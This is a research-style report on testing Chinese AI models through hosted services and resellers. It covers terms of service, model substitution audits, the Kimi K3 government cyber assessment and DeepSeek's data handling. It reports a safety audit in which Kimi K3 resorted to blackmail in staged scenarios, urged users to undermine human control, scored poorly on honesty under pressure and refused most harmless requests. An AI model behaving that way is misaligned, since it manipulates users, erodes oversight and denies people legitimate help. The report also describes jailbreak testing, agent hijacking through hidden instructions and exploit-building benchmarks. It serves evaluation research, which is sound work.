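Alibaba claims no ownership of the answers, so a laboratory can generally publish them, but it may not use them to "train or develop products or services that compete" with Alibaba's. This doesn't affect a university, but a company that sells its own models, such as Cohere, could publish a safety score for Qwen4-Max and might still breach the terms if it trained its own safety filter on the answers. Alibaba Cloud's terms for the trial service on the Chinese site are much stricter. Customers may use the model's output only to evaluate its performance, and may not pass it to any third party. A tester could probably report that the model refused 310 requests out of 500, but not print the other 190 answers or share them with a second laboratory for checking.

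Alibaba can act quickly if it objects to a test. Qwen Cloud may suspend or close an account as soon as it gives notice if "in our sole opinion" the customer has broken the terms or could harm anyone. It may also report the customer to regulators or police in any jurisdiction. After a closure, the customer must delete any text or data "made available to you via the Services". Read literally, this could require a laboratory to delete the answers it has collected, although the laboratory could reply that the terms for models make the answers its own content. It would be better to settle this question before the test.

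The agreement makes no exception for good-faith safety research and describes no programme through which researchers can apply for access. Alibaba may have such a programme outside the contract, and a tester should ask. If it doesn't, the tester should request written permission to use jailbreaks as well as plain requests, and to keep and publish the results. Alibaba seems willing to negotiate somewhat, at least about its filters, since its terms for models warn of the risks to customers who ask it to change its "detecting threshold". A lower threshold could let a tester see more of what the model itself does, but the tester would have to report the change, because ordinary customers would get different results.

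### What a Singapore result shows about Beijing

Most foreign testers will use the international edition, while most of Alibaba's Chinese customers use the Chinese one. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Make your first API call to Qwen* in December 2025, the international edition (Singapore) and the Chinese edition (Beijing) differed in models and prices. Software tools also treat them as separate providers. For example, LiteLLM, a program that connects developers to many AI services, has one route for Qwen Cloud and another for its mainland counterpart, the Qianwen AI Platform, according to its documentation page *QwenCloud and Qianwen AI Platform (Qwen models)*.

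A refusal rate measured in Singapore holds for Beijing only if both editions run the same version of the model, with the same filters and the same system instructions (text that the provider or developer places before the user's message to steer the model). The version is the easiest to check, at least when both services offer a model name that includes a date. But Alibaba Cloud says that features made for the mainland market appear on the Chinese site first, and that some products differ between the sites because of compliance requirements. Someone who compares the two editions in the week of a launch could therefore be testing different software.

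Filters are harder to compare because Alibaba reveals little about them. Qwen Cloud tells customers only that its models have "built-in compliance checking". Under the contract, automated systems may also look for content that violates "the applicable laws and the Terms", and those laws differ between Singapore and Beijing. China's rules on political content give Alibaba a legal reason to block questions in the Beijing edition that the Singapore edition may answer. There is less reason to expect a difference on nerve agents, because no government wants a chatbot to explain them.

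How well a Singapore result applies to Beijing also depends on whether the model answered or refused. If Qwen4-Max can write a working exploit in Singapore, the same version in Beijing has the same ability, even if a filter there blocks the answer. A refusal in Singapore is much weaker evidence about Beijing, because it may come from a filter or an instruction that only the international edition has.

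The best evidence would come from sending the same 500 requests to both the Beijing and Singapore editions. Suppose the Beijing edition refuses 420 and the Singapore edition refuses 400. If the tester had used a different random set of requests for each edition, a gap of 20 could easily be luck. With identical requests, the tester can focus on those that only one edition refused. Suppose there were 30 that only the Beijing edition refused and 10 that only the Singapore edition refused. If the editions were equally strict, those 40 requests should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about twice in a thousand tries. This would be fairly strong evidence that the Beijing edition is stricter.

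This comparison would show that the editions differ, but not why. For Qwen3.8-Max, the previous flagship, a laboratory with enough hardware could add a third run on the downloaded weights, with no filter and only the laboratory's own system instructions. If the downloaded model answers a request that both hosted editions refuse, the cause is probably something Alibaba adds to the service. The third run could cover only the text requests, and it isn't possible for Qwen4-Max, whose weights can't be downloaded.

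### Which providers need a Chinese phone number

Alibaba and Xiaomi both let overseas users sign up for their APIs without a Chinese phone number. Xiaomi's overseas users register by email, and its *Account and Authentication* says they pay in US dollars. The companies do ask for a Chinese number on some of their mainland services, which may be why some people believe every Chinese API requires one.

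| Service | What a new customer needs | Chinese phone number? | Date of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud, Chinese site | Mobile number, then real-name verification | Yes | Undated |
| Alibaba Cloud, international site | Email and a mobile number | No, the number must be from outside the mainland | Undated |
| Qwen Cloud | GitHub account or email | No | April 2026 |
| Xiaomi, mainland users | Mobile number or a linked account such as WeChat; real-name verification before paying | Usually | June 2026 |
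| Xiaomi, overseas users | Email, Google or Facebook | No | June 2026 |
| Tencent Cloud, Chinese site, for individuals from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan | Personal real-name verification | Not specified | Undated |

Tencent's rule shows that even a Chinese site may accept some people from outside the mainland. But the account belongs to an individual, so a laboratory in Hong Kong would have to test in an employee's name. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Baidu each set their own conditions, which may differ from Alibaba's, so a tester should check their current sign-up pages.

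Testers may also lose an account after getting one. Xiaomi warns that its system may block an account for "abnormal usage behavior" after detecting certain keywords, and a set of harmful requests contains many of them. The company reviews these blocks by hand and offers to help users flagged by mistake. A tester would do well to write to Xiaomi before sending the first request, since it may be hard to convince a reviewer after a block.

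## Testing through resellers: whether the answers come from the named model

An American laboratory that can't buy ByteDance's models from BytePlus may find one at a reseller. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) used OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to many model hosts, to collect 500 answers from ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro. The laboratory should first ask the reseller whether ByteDance lets it serve American customers. Even if the reseller says yes, a tester can't assume that Seed 2.0 Pro wrote all 500 answers.

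### From the tester to the model and back

The tester's key comes from the reseller. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the reseller receives each request, picks one of its own accounts with a provider, forwards the request under that account's key and passes the answer back. Both connections are encrypted, but the reseller decrypts the traffic in between, so it can read and change both requests and answers. The provider may itself be another reseller, in which case the tester can't tell which company altered an answer.

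A host can profit most by sending some requests to a cheaper model. It can also run a compressed copy of the named model, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Compression is hard to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish text written by four models from text written by their compressed copies, and the classifiers did no better than chance.

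Hosts sometimes add their own instructions to a request, which may increase the number of input tokens they bill. One host of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 charged Parikh for 19 more input tokens than other hosts did for the same question. The difference almost disappeared when the request included system instructions, so the host had probably been adding default ones when there were none. A tester who leaves the system instructions blank may therefore be testing the model with the host's instructions.

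Resellers can also shorten a conversation before passing it to the model. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, told GPT-4o some facts early in a 25-turn conversation and asked for them again near the end. At turn 24, OpenAI's own API gave the right answer in all five runs, while one reseller's API did so in only one. A jailbreak that builds up over many turns might fail at such a reseller simply because the model never sees the early turns.

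A model may refuse more often through a reseller even when its other answers show no detectable difference. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put harmless questions to Claude Opus 5 through one reseller and got 29 refusals in 135 answers, compared with one refusal through Anthropic's API. They detected no difference in the remaining answers. An extra filter or a cautious hidden instruction would explain the extra refusals, but the study couldn't establish the cause. Another reseller disabled three of the researchers' keys after safety refusals, although they hadn't asked for anything dangerous. A safety tester should get the reseller's permission as well as the developer's.

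A reseller can keep a copy of every prompt without leaving a trace in the answers, so private test questions are exposed to one more company. Tests of agents (models that use software tools) carry a further risk. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study of 428 cheap routing services, of which 9 inserted malicious tool calls into answers and 18 misused credentials that passed through them.

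### Partners, routing companies and unofficial sellers

Some resellers are much easier to trust than others. Microsoft's Azure sells OpenAI's models as a publicly documented partner. A routing company such as OpenRouter may have no special relationship with a model's developer, but it discloses which host handles the request. If something looks wrong, the tester knows which company to ask.

Unofficial sellers offer access through their own accounts and don't say where the requests go. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services "shadow APIs" and found 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. Four had shut down by the time the audit appeared, so nobody can repeat a test that relied on those four.

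This trade mostly brings American models into countries where their developers don't offer them. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a summary of a ChinaTalk investigation, describes sellers in China offering Anthropic's Claude for as little as a tenth of the usual price. Some sellers pool accounts or use stolen credit cards, and some sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data. ChinaTalk relied largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, but a laboratory still has no good reason to use such a seller, whose access may break the developer's terms or the law.

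### What auditors have found

Auditors can't see which model a reseller is running, so they compare its answers with answers from a source they trust. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected many completions of the same prompts from each and tested statistically whether the two sets could have come from the same source. Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. Lin and colleagues trained a classifier on answers from the developers' own APIs, while Wu and colleagues used questions that the named model usually gets right and cheaper models get wrong.

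Parikh's simpler fingerprint consists of one-word answers to requests such as "Name a bird". Forty such answers were enough to identify the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead offered models several equivalent tools, such as rival calendar apps, and recorded which one they chose.

| Audit | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 services running Meta's Llama models | 11 differed from Meta's weights |
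| Zhang and colleagues | 24 model offers from 3 unofficial sellers | 11 matched a different model |
| Lin and colleagues | 10 commercial resellers | For GPT-5, 13% to 97% of answers matched, depending on the reseller |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 | 9 differed on at least one model |
| Parikh | 96 offers of 13 open-weight models on OpenRouter | 4 did not match the named model |
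| Wang and colleagues | 9 OpenAI models on OpenRouter | None differed from OpenAI's API |

The results for OpenRouter are much better than those for unofficial sellers, but a difference detected by a test doesn't prove that anyone swapped the model. Hidden instructions can cause false alarms. When Wang and colleagues added system instructions to five models without changing the weights, Gao's test wrongly reported a different model in 10 of 15 cases, and their own test did so in one case. Results also change over time. When Wu and colleagues repeated their checks 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 reseller-model pairs had gained or lost a warning.

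In the clearest case of substitution on OpenRouter, a host sold Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The model's answers identified it as Gemma, and the host's token counts matched Gemma's exactly. The host insisted that it was running Meta's official release, but within a week of Parikh's report the offer was gone from OpenRouter. When Parikh let OpenRouter choose the host on the day of the audit, four of ten requests for Maverick went to this one. A tester should therefore specify the host and turn off automatic switching between hosts.

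Paying more does not reliably protect against substitution. Wu and colleagues found differences at seven of ten cheap resellers and at two of ten that charged the official price or more, but the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between a seller's price and its loss of accuracy.

### How far the scores moved

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API, but about 37% through each of the three unofficial sellers that Zhang and colleagues tested. Under a jailbreak that writes the request backwards, the model's harmfulness score (higher means more harmful answers) was 0.90 through Google's API and about 0.67 through the sellers. Someone who tested only through the sellers would have thought the model considerably safer than it was.

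Yet the fingerprint at all three sellers matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers turned off or cut back the model's reasoning to save money. A seller can therefore pass a fingerprint check even when the safety score measured through it is badly wrong.

Results can also differ widely between ordinary hosts. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash missed 61% of one set of checks when Baidu hosted it and 42% when Novita did. The researchers could see this difference because they kept each run on a single host. A tester who lets a routing company mix the two hosts gets an average that doesn't match the miss rate on either one.

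Nearly all audits of closed models have tested American ones, and their failure rates may not apply to Doubao or Qwen. Seed 2.0 Pro, for example, costs far less than the leading American models, so a reseller saves less by replacing it. Zhang and colleagues checked two of DeepSeek's models, which are also cheap, at each of the three sellers, and four of the six offers matched something else. In two cases a model without extended reasoning seemed to be answering for DeepSeek's reasoning model, and in another the answers resembled those of a small Google model. Six offers are too few to estimate a rate for Chinese models, but they show that the problem also affects cheap Chinese ones.

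Even when a reseller supplies the genuine ByteDance model, the refusal rate may depend on whether it buys from Volcano Engine or BytePlus.

### A 12% refusal rate

Suppose a tester sends 500 jailbreak requests to a closed model through a reseller and counts 60 refusals, or 12%. Unknown to the tester, the reseller sent 30% of the requests to another model. The named model therefore received 350 requests and the other received 150. Many combinations add up to 60 refusals:

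| Refusals by the named model (of 350) | Refusals by the other model (of 150) | Total (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 60 (40%) | 60 (12%) |
| 21 (6%) | 39 (26%) | 60 (12%) |
| 57 (16%) | 3 (2%) | 60 (12%) |
| 60 (17%) | 0 (0%) | 60 (12%) |

In the second row, the tester reports a refusal rate double the named model's real one. In the third row, the model looks less safe than it is. If a different model answers 30% of the requests, a measured refusal rate of 12% is compatible with any true rate from 0% to about 17%.

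The usual margin of error doesn't account for this. For 60 refusals in 500 requests, the margin is about three percentage points either way, giving a range that excludes both 6% and 16%. Sending 10,000 requests would shrink the margin to well under one point, but it would still be centred on the same wrong figure.

The tester could correct the result if they knew what share of requests the reseller sent to the other model and how often that model refuses. With a 30% share, the measured refusal rate is 0.7 times the named model's rate plus 0.3 times the other model's. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) uses the same kind of mixture in IRIS, an audit that asks models for random numbers and looks for patterns typical of each model. When IRIS already had samples of the substitute, it estimated the replaced share to within about four percentage points. An error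 of that size would put the 30% share between 26% and 34%. If the other model refused 26% of requests, the named model's rate would then be between about 5% and 7%, before allowing for sampling error.

But auditors often miss partial replacement. Wang and colleagues' test accepted as genuine a mixture in which GPT-4o mini answered half the requests for GPT-4o. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, replacing a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of Luna, a cheaper model from the same family, triggered a warning only 4% of the time. IRIS detected a 30% replacement in 85% of trials on average, but that average covers only pairs of models that its designers had found distinguishable enough. Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

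### Why a reference copy helps

With an open-weight model, the tester can download the weights and calculate how likely the model was to write each answer. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) uses these likelihoods to separate honest variation from substitution. Changing the temperature, the setting for randomness, shifts the likelihoods of all the answers together, while replacing one answer in ten leaves a few that are very unlikely for the named model. The method adjusts for the overall shift and then counts the very unlikely answers.

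The test used 200 requests and cost less than 16 cents in API charges. Across 16 combinations of model, substitute and settings, it caught a 10% replacement in a median of 99% of simulated audits. The false-alarm rate was at most 7% at each of 26 apparently honest hosts. The test failed completely in one combination, where the substitute was an older Qwen model on its developer's own platform, so even having the weights doesn't guarantee detection.

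Only the developer can run this calculation for a closed model. The next best reference is the developer's own API, which Wang and colleagues used to check OpenAI's models on OpenRouter. An American tester can do the same for Qwen4-Max because Alibaba sells it directly, but then has little need for a reseller. A tester who uses a reseller because of a region lock usually can't access the official API to make the comparison. Parikh's fingerprint of Seed 2.0 Pro came from answers obtained through OpenRouter, so it could show that OpenRouter's model had changed since October, but not whether the model was genuine originally.

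A partner laboratory in a country that BytePlus accepts could provide reference answers, if the terms allow it. The partner would need to ask only a few dozen harmless questions, a much smaller favor than sending 500 harmful ones under its own name. If the reseller's answers matched, that would be good evidence that they come from the named model, though the reseller could still filter harmful requests differently.

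Some models are closed only for a few weeks, until the developer releases the weights. A tester who uses a reseller in the meantime should save every prompt, answer and setting. Once the weights are out, anyone with enough hardware can check whether the saved answers plausibly came from the named model.

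## Kimi K3 in July 2026: a government test before the weights were released

The British and American governments tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 during the eleven days in July 2026 when it was a closed model. They ran far fewer kinds of test than CAISI had just run on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and said this was because of how K3 was hosted.

Moonshot opened K3 to the public on July 16 through its website, apps and API, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) promised the full weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on July 23 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Around two days later, the Hugging Face page for the weights, *Kimi-K3* (2026), still showed a countdown and 230 people waiting. Moonshot met its deadline, and Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) noted the release on July 27 and gave the download size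 as 1.56 terabytes. The agencies updated their assessment on August 12.

The early date made the test more useful. Until July 27, Moonshot could still have delayed releasing the weights or trained the model further, but afterwards anyone could keep a copy. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A thorough test in September would have come too late to affect the release, though there is no public sign that the July test affected it either.

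### The two cyber tests

The agencies used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, to measure how well K3 could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Its 41 tasks all involve flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones that the model reaches across all the tasks. Early milestones include making the engine crash, and the most serious is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

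K3 scored 32% on the test's 41 tasks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76% for the leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). All of K3's points came from partial progress, because it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any task. The most capable models achieved it on 20 tasks on average.

The other test was "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. According to TechInformed, the attacker starts with reconnaissance and a web exploit, steals credentials, moves between machines, compromises the system that builds the company's software and finally removes data. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11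 and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Four closed models had done so in earlier tests, and the best two succeeded six and seven times out of ten. One success shows that K3 can finish the attack, but its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network was also an easy target, with a deliberate way in, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network.

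The agencies wanted to compare what each model could do at its best, so they tested the American models with system-level safeguards, such as separate filters, turned off. The public versions have those safeguards on, so a criminal choosing between K3 and a public American model would have found a smaller difference in capability than the gap in scores.

The scores also depend on the setup. In an assessment of GLM-5.2 completed two weeks earlier, CAISI scored the model at 21.4% on ExploitBench, three points lower than in the joint assessment. The highest American score in that earlier assessment was 57.2%, for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so the later average of 76% must reflect newer models, a different setup or both. The agencies did not name the American models or explain the change. K3 probably does outperform GLM-5.2, since it also got further into the simulated network, but the exact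 size of its eight-point lead means little.

### How the agencies reached K3

The agencies' only statement about access was that they had run "a selective set of cyber evaluations" because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They did not say what those specifics were, who hosted the model they tested or whether Moonshot knew about the test.

The most obvious way for the agencies to have reached the model is Moonshot's own API, which any paying customer could use from July 16. But Moonshot was also preparing the release with "inference partners", companies that run models for customers, and one of them could have hosted the test. Moonshot might even have lent the agencies the weights. No public document shows which route they used.

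Both agencies usually avoid the developer's service when they test open-weight models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers rather than query Z.ai's API or any outside host's. UK AISI says in a footnote that it did not use first-party providers for the open-weight models in its July comparison. In the same article, published before K3's weights were out, it said it intended to test K3 "on this same basis" once they were public. UK AISI was thus waiting for the weights before running its usual tests, and did the smaller joint assessment in the meantime.

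The most likely explanation is that the agencies had only hosted access and held back tests they would normally run on machines they control, partly because a host can read private test questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agencies said they used both public and private benchmarks. ExploitBench is public, so the private one was presumably The Last Ones. Whoever hosted K3 could have seen every command it tried on that test's network and every response it got. The agencies must have trusted the host or decided that this test was no longer worth protecting.

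There may have been technical problems too. Moonshot warned that K3's output could become "highly unstable" if the tester's software didn't send back all of the model's earlier reasoning with each new message. CAISI had allowed GLM-5.2 up to 300 messages per ExploitBench task, so a host or program that dropped the reasoning could have spoiled a run without an obvious error. K3 also launched with only its maximum level of reasoning, which would have made long tests slower. The agencies may have used only the tests they could get working in a week.

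Cost is a less plausible obstacle. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens, or $0.30 for input it had recently processed and stored, and said that more than 90% of input in coding work qualified for the lower price. If 90% qualified, 100 million input tokens would cost about $57. Even with output at $15 per million tokens, a government laboratory could have afforded ten full attempts at The Last Ones.

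### The wider test of GLM-5.2

With K3's weights, the agencies might have done an assessment like CAISI's of GLM-5.2. According to CAISI (2026), Z.ai released that model with open weights on June 16, and CAISI completed its assessment on July 8.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights public at the time? | Yes | No |
| Where the model ran | CAISI's own cloud servers | Not stated |
| Time from the model's release | 22 days to completion | 7 days to publication |
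| Cyber skills | ExploitBench and 285 hacking puzzles | ExploitBench and The Last Ones |
| Software, science and mathematics | Seven benchmarks | None |
| Agent hijacking | 31 public attacks, plus an automated search for new ones | None |
| Harmful requests and jailbreaks | Cyber and biology | Only whether K3 attempted the cyber tests |

In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material the model reads while working for a user, such as an email or a calendar entry. None of the public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 seemed to resist these longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. The agencies published nothing comparable for K3.

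The gap is most serious for refusals. CAISI sent GLM-5.2 a private set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused to continue during ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.

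If CAISI had run only ExploitBench on GLM-5.2, it would have found that the model builds exploits when asked, but not that it usually refuses openly malicious requests. The public evidence on K3 from July is limited in the same way. The agencies found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on the network, but they did not report how it responded to openly malicious requests or to questions about biology.

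They may have left out these tests because hosted access makes the results harder to interpret. CAISI cautioned that tests run through an API could give different results from its own, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations". A refusal may come from the host's filter, as with Alibaba's two editions, while a working exploit shows what the model can do wherever it runs.

The agencies gave hosting as their only reason for the smaller test, but they also had much less time. They published a week after K3's launch, while CAISI took about three weeks to assess GLM-5.2, so they might have run a smaller test even with the weights. They probably had no particular difficulty with Moonshot, since CAISI tested the company's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, on software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics as well as cyber skills.

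### Why one benchmark gives a wider margin of error

CAISI combines each model's cyber results into a single ability score, and K3's score had a wider confidence interval than the others. The agencies said this was because they had estimated K3's score from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores came from more tasks in more areas of cybersecurity. K3's results on The Last Ones did not count towards its score.

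The method, item response theory, was developed for exams taken by people. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and the chance rises with its ability. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%.

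Testing a model on more tasks narrows the margin of error. Suppose a model attempts 41 tasks of similar difficulty, each graded pass or fail, and passes a third of them. The 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. If the model also attempts the 285 puzzles that CAISI used for GLM-5.2 and passes a third of those, the margin falls to about 5 points, because a few lucky or unlucky results matter much less with eight times as many tasks. ExploitBench gives partial credit, so the real calculation is more complicated, but adding tasks still narrows the margin.

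This margin doesn't cover the risk that ExploitBench is unrepresentative of cyber skills in general. All 41 of its tasks concern one piece of software, and models can rank differently on different benchmarks. In CAISI's July results, Mythos Preview beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 57% to 41% on ExploitBench but lost 66% to 71% on the hacking puzzles.

K3 might be unusually weak at exploits compared with its other cyber skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained it on answers from Anthropic's Claude models, as a White House adviser had alleged. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from Claude would contain little about exploits. This explanation is the outlet's speculation, but it fits K3's results fairly well. K3 got about 60% as far as the leading American models in the simulated network, but only 42%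 of their score on ExploitBench. The comparison is rough because later steps in the network are harder than early ones. If the explanation is right, an ability score based only on ExploitBench understates K3's other cyber skills.

### Tests after the weights came out

From July 27, the agencies could have tested K3 privately. Its license sets no special conditions for internal use, according to TechInformed. Moonshot recommended using at least 64 accelerators (specialized AI chips), mainly for efficiency, and a government can rent those.

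Neither agency appears to have published a fuller test of K3 by early December 2026. The August 12 update came 16 days after the weights were released, but the assessment still consists of two cyber tests, and K3's ExploitBench score is the one that newspapers reported in July. The agencies may have tested K3 again without publishing the results, and they may also have moved on to stronger models. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a series of harder networks that the institute has built since April, when a model first completed The Last Ones.

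In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, the independent researcher Agarwal (2026) tested K3 on Moonshot's servers through OpenRouter, then tested the official weights on servers run by Together, an American hosting company. The two sets of results differed greatly.

| Measure | Moonshot's servers, reasoning on | Official weights at Together, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario | 4% | 22% to 26% |
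| Honesty under pressure (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Tried to persuade users to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Refused harmless requests | 70% | 4% |

A tester with only Moonshot's service would have judged K3 much better behaved, and much more prone to refuse harmless questions, than a tester with the weights would have. But the model reasoned before answering on Moonshot's servers and not on Together's, so it's unclear from Agarwal's audit how much of the difference came from the hosting. Running the official weights with reasoning on would have helped to separate the effects of hosting and reasoning. The audit is also small, with 100 attempts at each staged scenario.

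The refusals are the clearest evidence that hosting affects test results. Moonshot's servers returned blank responses to most of the harmless test prompts and to 93% of a set of harmless biology questions. Agarwal attributes this to a filter that Moonshot had placed in front of the model. That is plausible, although a reasoning model can also return a blank if it runs out of tokens before it starts its answer. If the agencies used the same service in July, any such filter evidently didn't stop their cyber tests. It may have covered other subjects, or Moonshot may have added it later.

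Agarwal also lost an account during the audit, when OpenAI revoked the researcher's API key for prohibited biological use after biology test questions had passed through it. Testers evidently risk losing access partway through a safety test with American providers as well as Chinese ones.

Later research has covered some of the areas that the agencies left out. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper about an unrelated family of open models, included K3 as a comparison on 88 sets of chat safety tests, with 16,458 graded answers per model, and on 311 agent tasks, some of which involved openly malicious requests or instructions hidden in the material the agent read. These tests are much broader than the July assessment, but they came about four months later, when K3's weights were already public.

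Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, again before releasing the weights, and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The agencies had measured this ability in K3, but until the K3.1 Pro weights came out, outsiders could check Moonshot's claim only through a hosted service. General capability tests were easier to arrange. A day after the launch, Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) already cited scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

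Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The concern was reasonable. In a test published on October 30, Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). By November it was the top open-weight model on a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI, although Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

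A delay like this gives governments more time to test a model before its weights are irreversibly released, but they also need suitable access. A developer could lend the weights to a government laboratory under a confidentiality agreement, or let it test the hosted model without filters or stored logs. Without such access, the agencies would have more time but face the same limits as in July. Some models' weights might never be released, because China's draft export controls of October 2026 would restrict the release of weights while allowing hosted services.

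## DeepSeek's servers and the secrecy of test questions

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so testers need its servers only to test how the official app or API behaves. DeepSeek's service is still the best example of what testers reveal by using a Chinese developer's service, because regulators and security researchers have examined how it handles data. Testers of Qwen4-Max or Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro reveal much the same information, and can't avoid this by downloading the model.

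### What DeepSeek learns about a tester

Opening an account is easy. DeepSeek's terms of use (2026) call for an email address or an account with another service and don't mention a Chinese phone number. DeepSeek starts collecting data once the account exists. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a center that scores AI developers on openness, quotes a detailed list of the data collected from an earlier version of DeepSeek's privacy policy. The current policy uses the same categories.

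| What DeepSeek may collect | What it could reveal about a tester |
|---|---|
| Email address or phone number, username, date of birth | The laboratory's name, if staff use work addresses |
| Internet address and approximate location | A university or government network |
| Device model, operating system, device identifiers | That the same person is working from several machines |
| Prompts, uploaded files, chat history | The test questions and any jailbreak that worked |
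| Features used and actions taken | When the test ran and how it proceeded |
| Payment orders and transactions | Who paid for the test |

In early 2025 the list also included keystroke patterns, according to Jitterbit's *Chinese GenAI Startup DeepSeek Sparks Global Privacy Debate*. The version Stanford CRFM quotes doesn't mention them, and they hardly matter when a program sends the test requests.

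The pattern of requests may reveal more than any single request. Few ordinary customers send 500 harmful requests in a fixed format and then repeat each one in 20 phrasings. An operator who sorted the requests by subject could see which dangers the laboratory worries about most. If the tester gave up on one jailbreak after ten attempts and used another for the rest of the run, the operator could also guess which one had worked.

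### How long the questions stay there

DeepSeek (2026) says in its privacy policy, updated in February 2026, that it collects, processes and stores personal data in China. It counts what users type as personal data and keeps it for as long as they have an account. It may keep the data after they close the account to meet legal obligations, improve its services or deal with a breach of its terms. Those terms forbid using the service to produce instructions for a crime, and many of the 500 requests are for such instructions.

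DeepSeek may also use prompts and answers to improve its technology, which includes training its models. It promises to do this only "to a minimal extent", after encrypting the data and removing anything that identifies a person. Users can opt out by turning off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting. A chemistry question is just as useful for training without the tester's name, so anonymizing the data protects the tester's identity but doesn't protect the test. Outsiders can't tell how much of this material DeepSeek uses. Stanford CRFM gave the company no points for disclosure of which user data goes into its models.

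The API has separate terms, which as of mid-2026 were still dated January 2025. DeepSeek (2025) does not promise in them to delete prompts or keep them out of training. The training opt-out might cover both the chat website and the API, since they share an account, but the API terms don't mention it. A tester should ask DeepSeek to confirm in writing that it applies. Alibaba, by contrast, promises in its contract not to train on prompts without the customer's agreement.

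DeepSeek places fewer restrictions than Alibaba on how customers use its models' answers. Customers may use them for academic research and to train other models. But DeepSeek reserves the right to review what users do and to build databases of the features of illegal content. A laboratory's harmful prompts could well end up in such a database and improve DeepSeek's filters. That might benefit the public, but the prompts would no longer be a reliable test.

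### What the Chinese state can demand

Foreign critics most often cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to support intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep secret what they know of it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request that help, and Article 28 allows up to 15 days' detention for obstructing their work.

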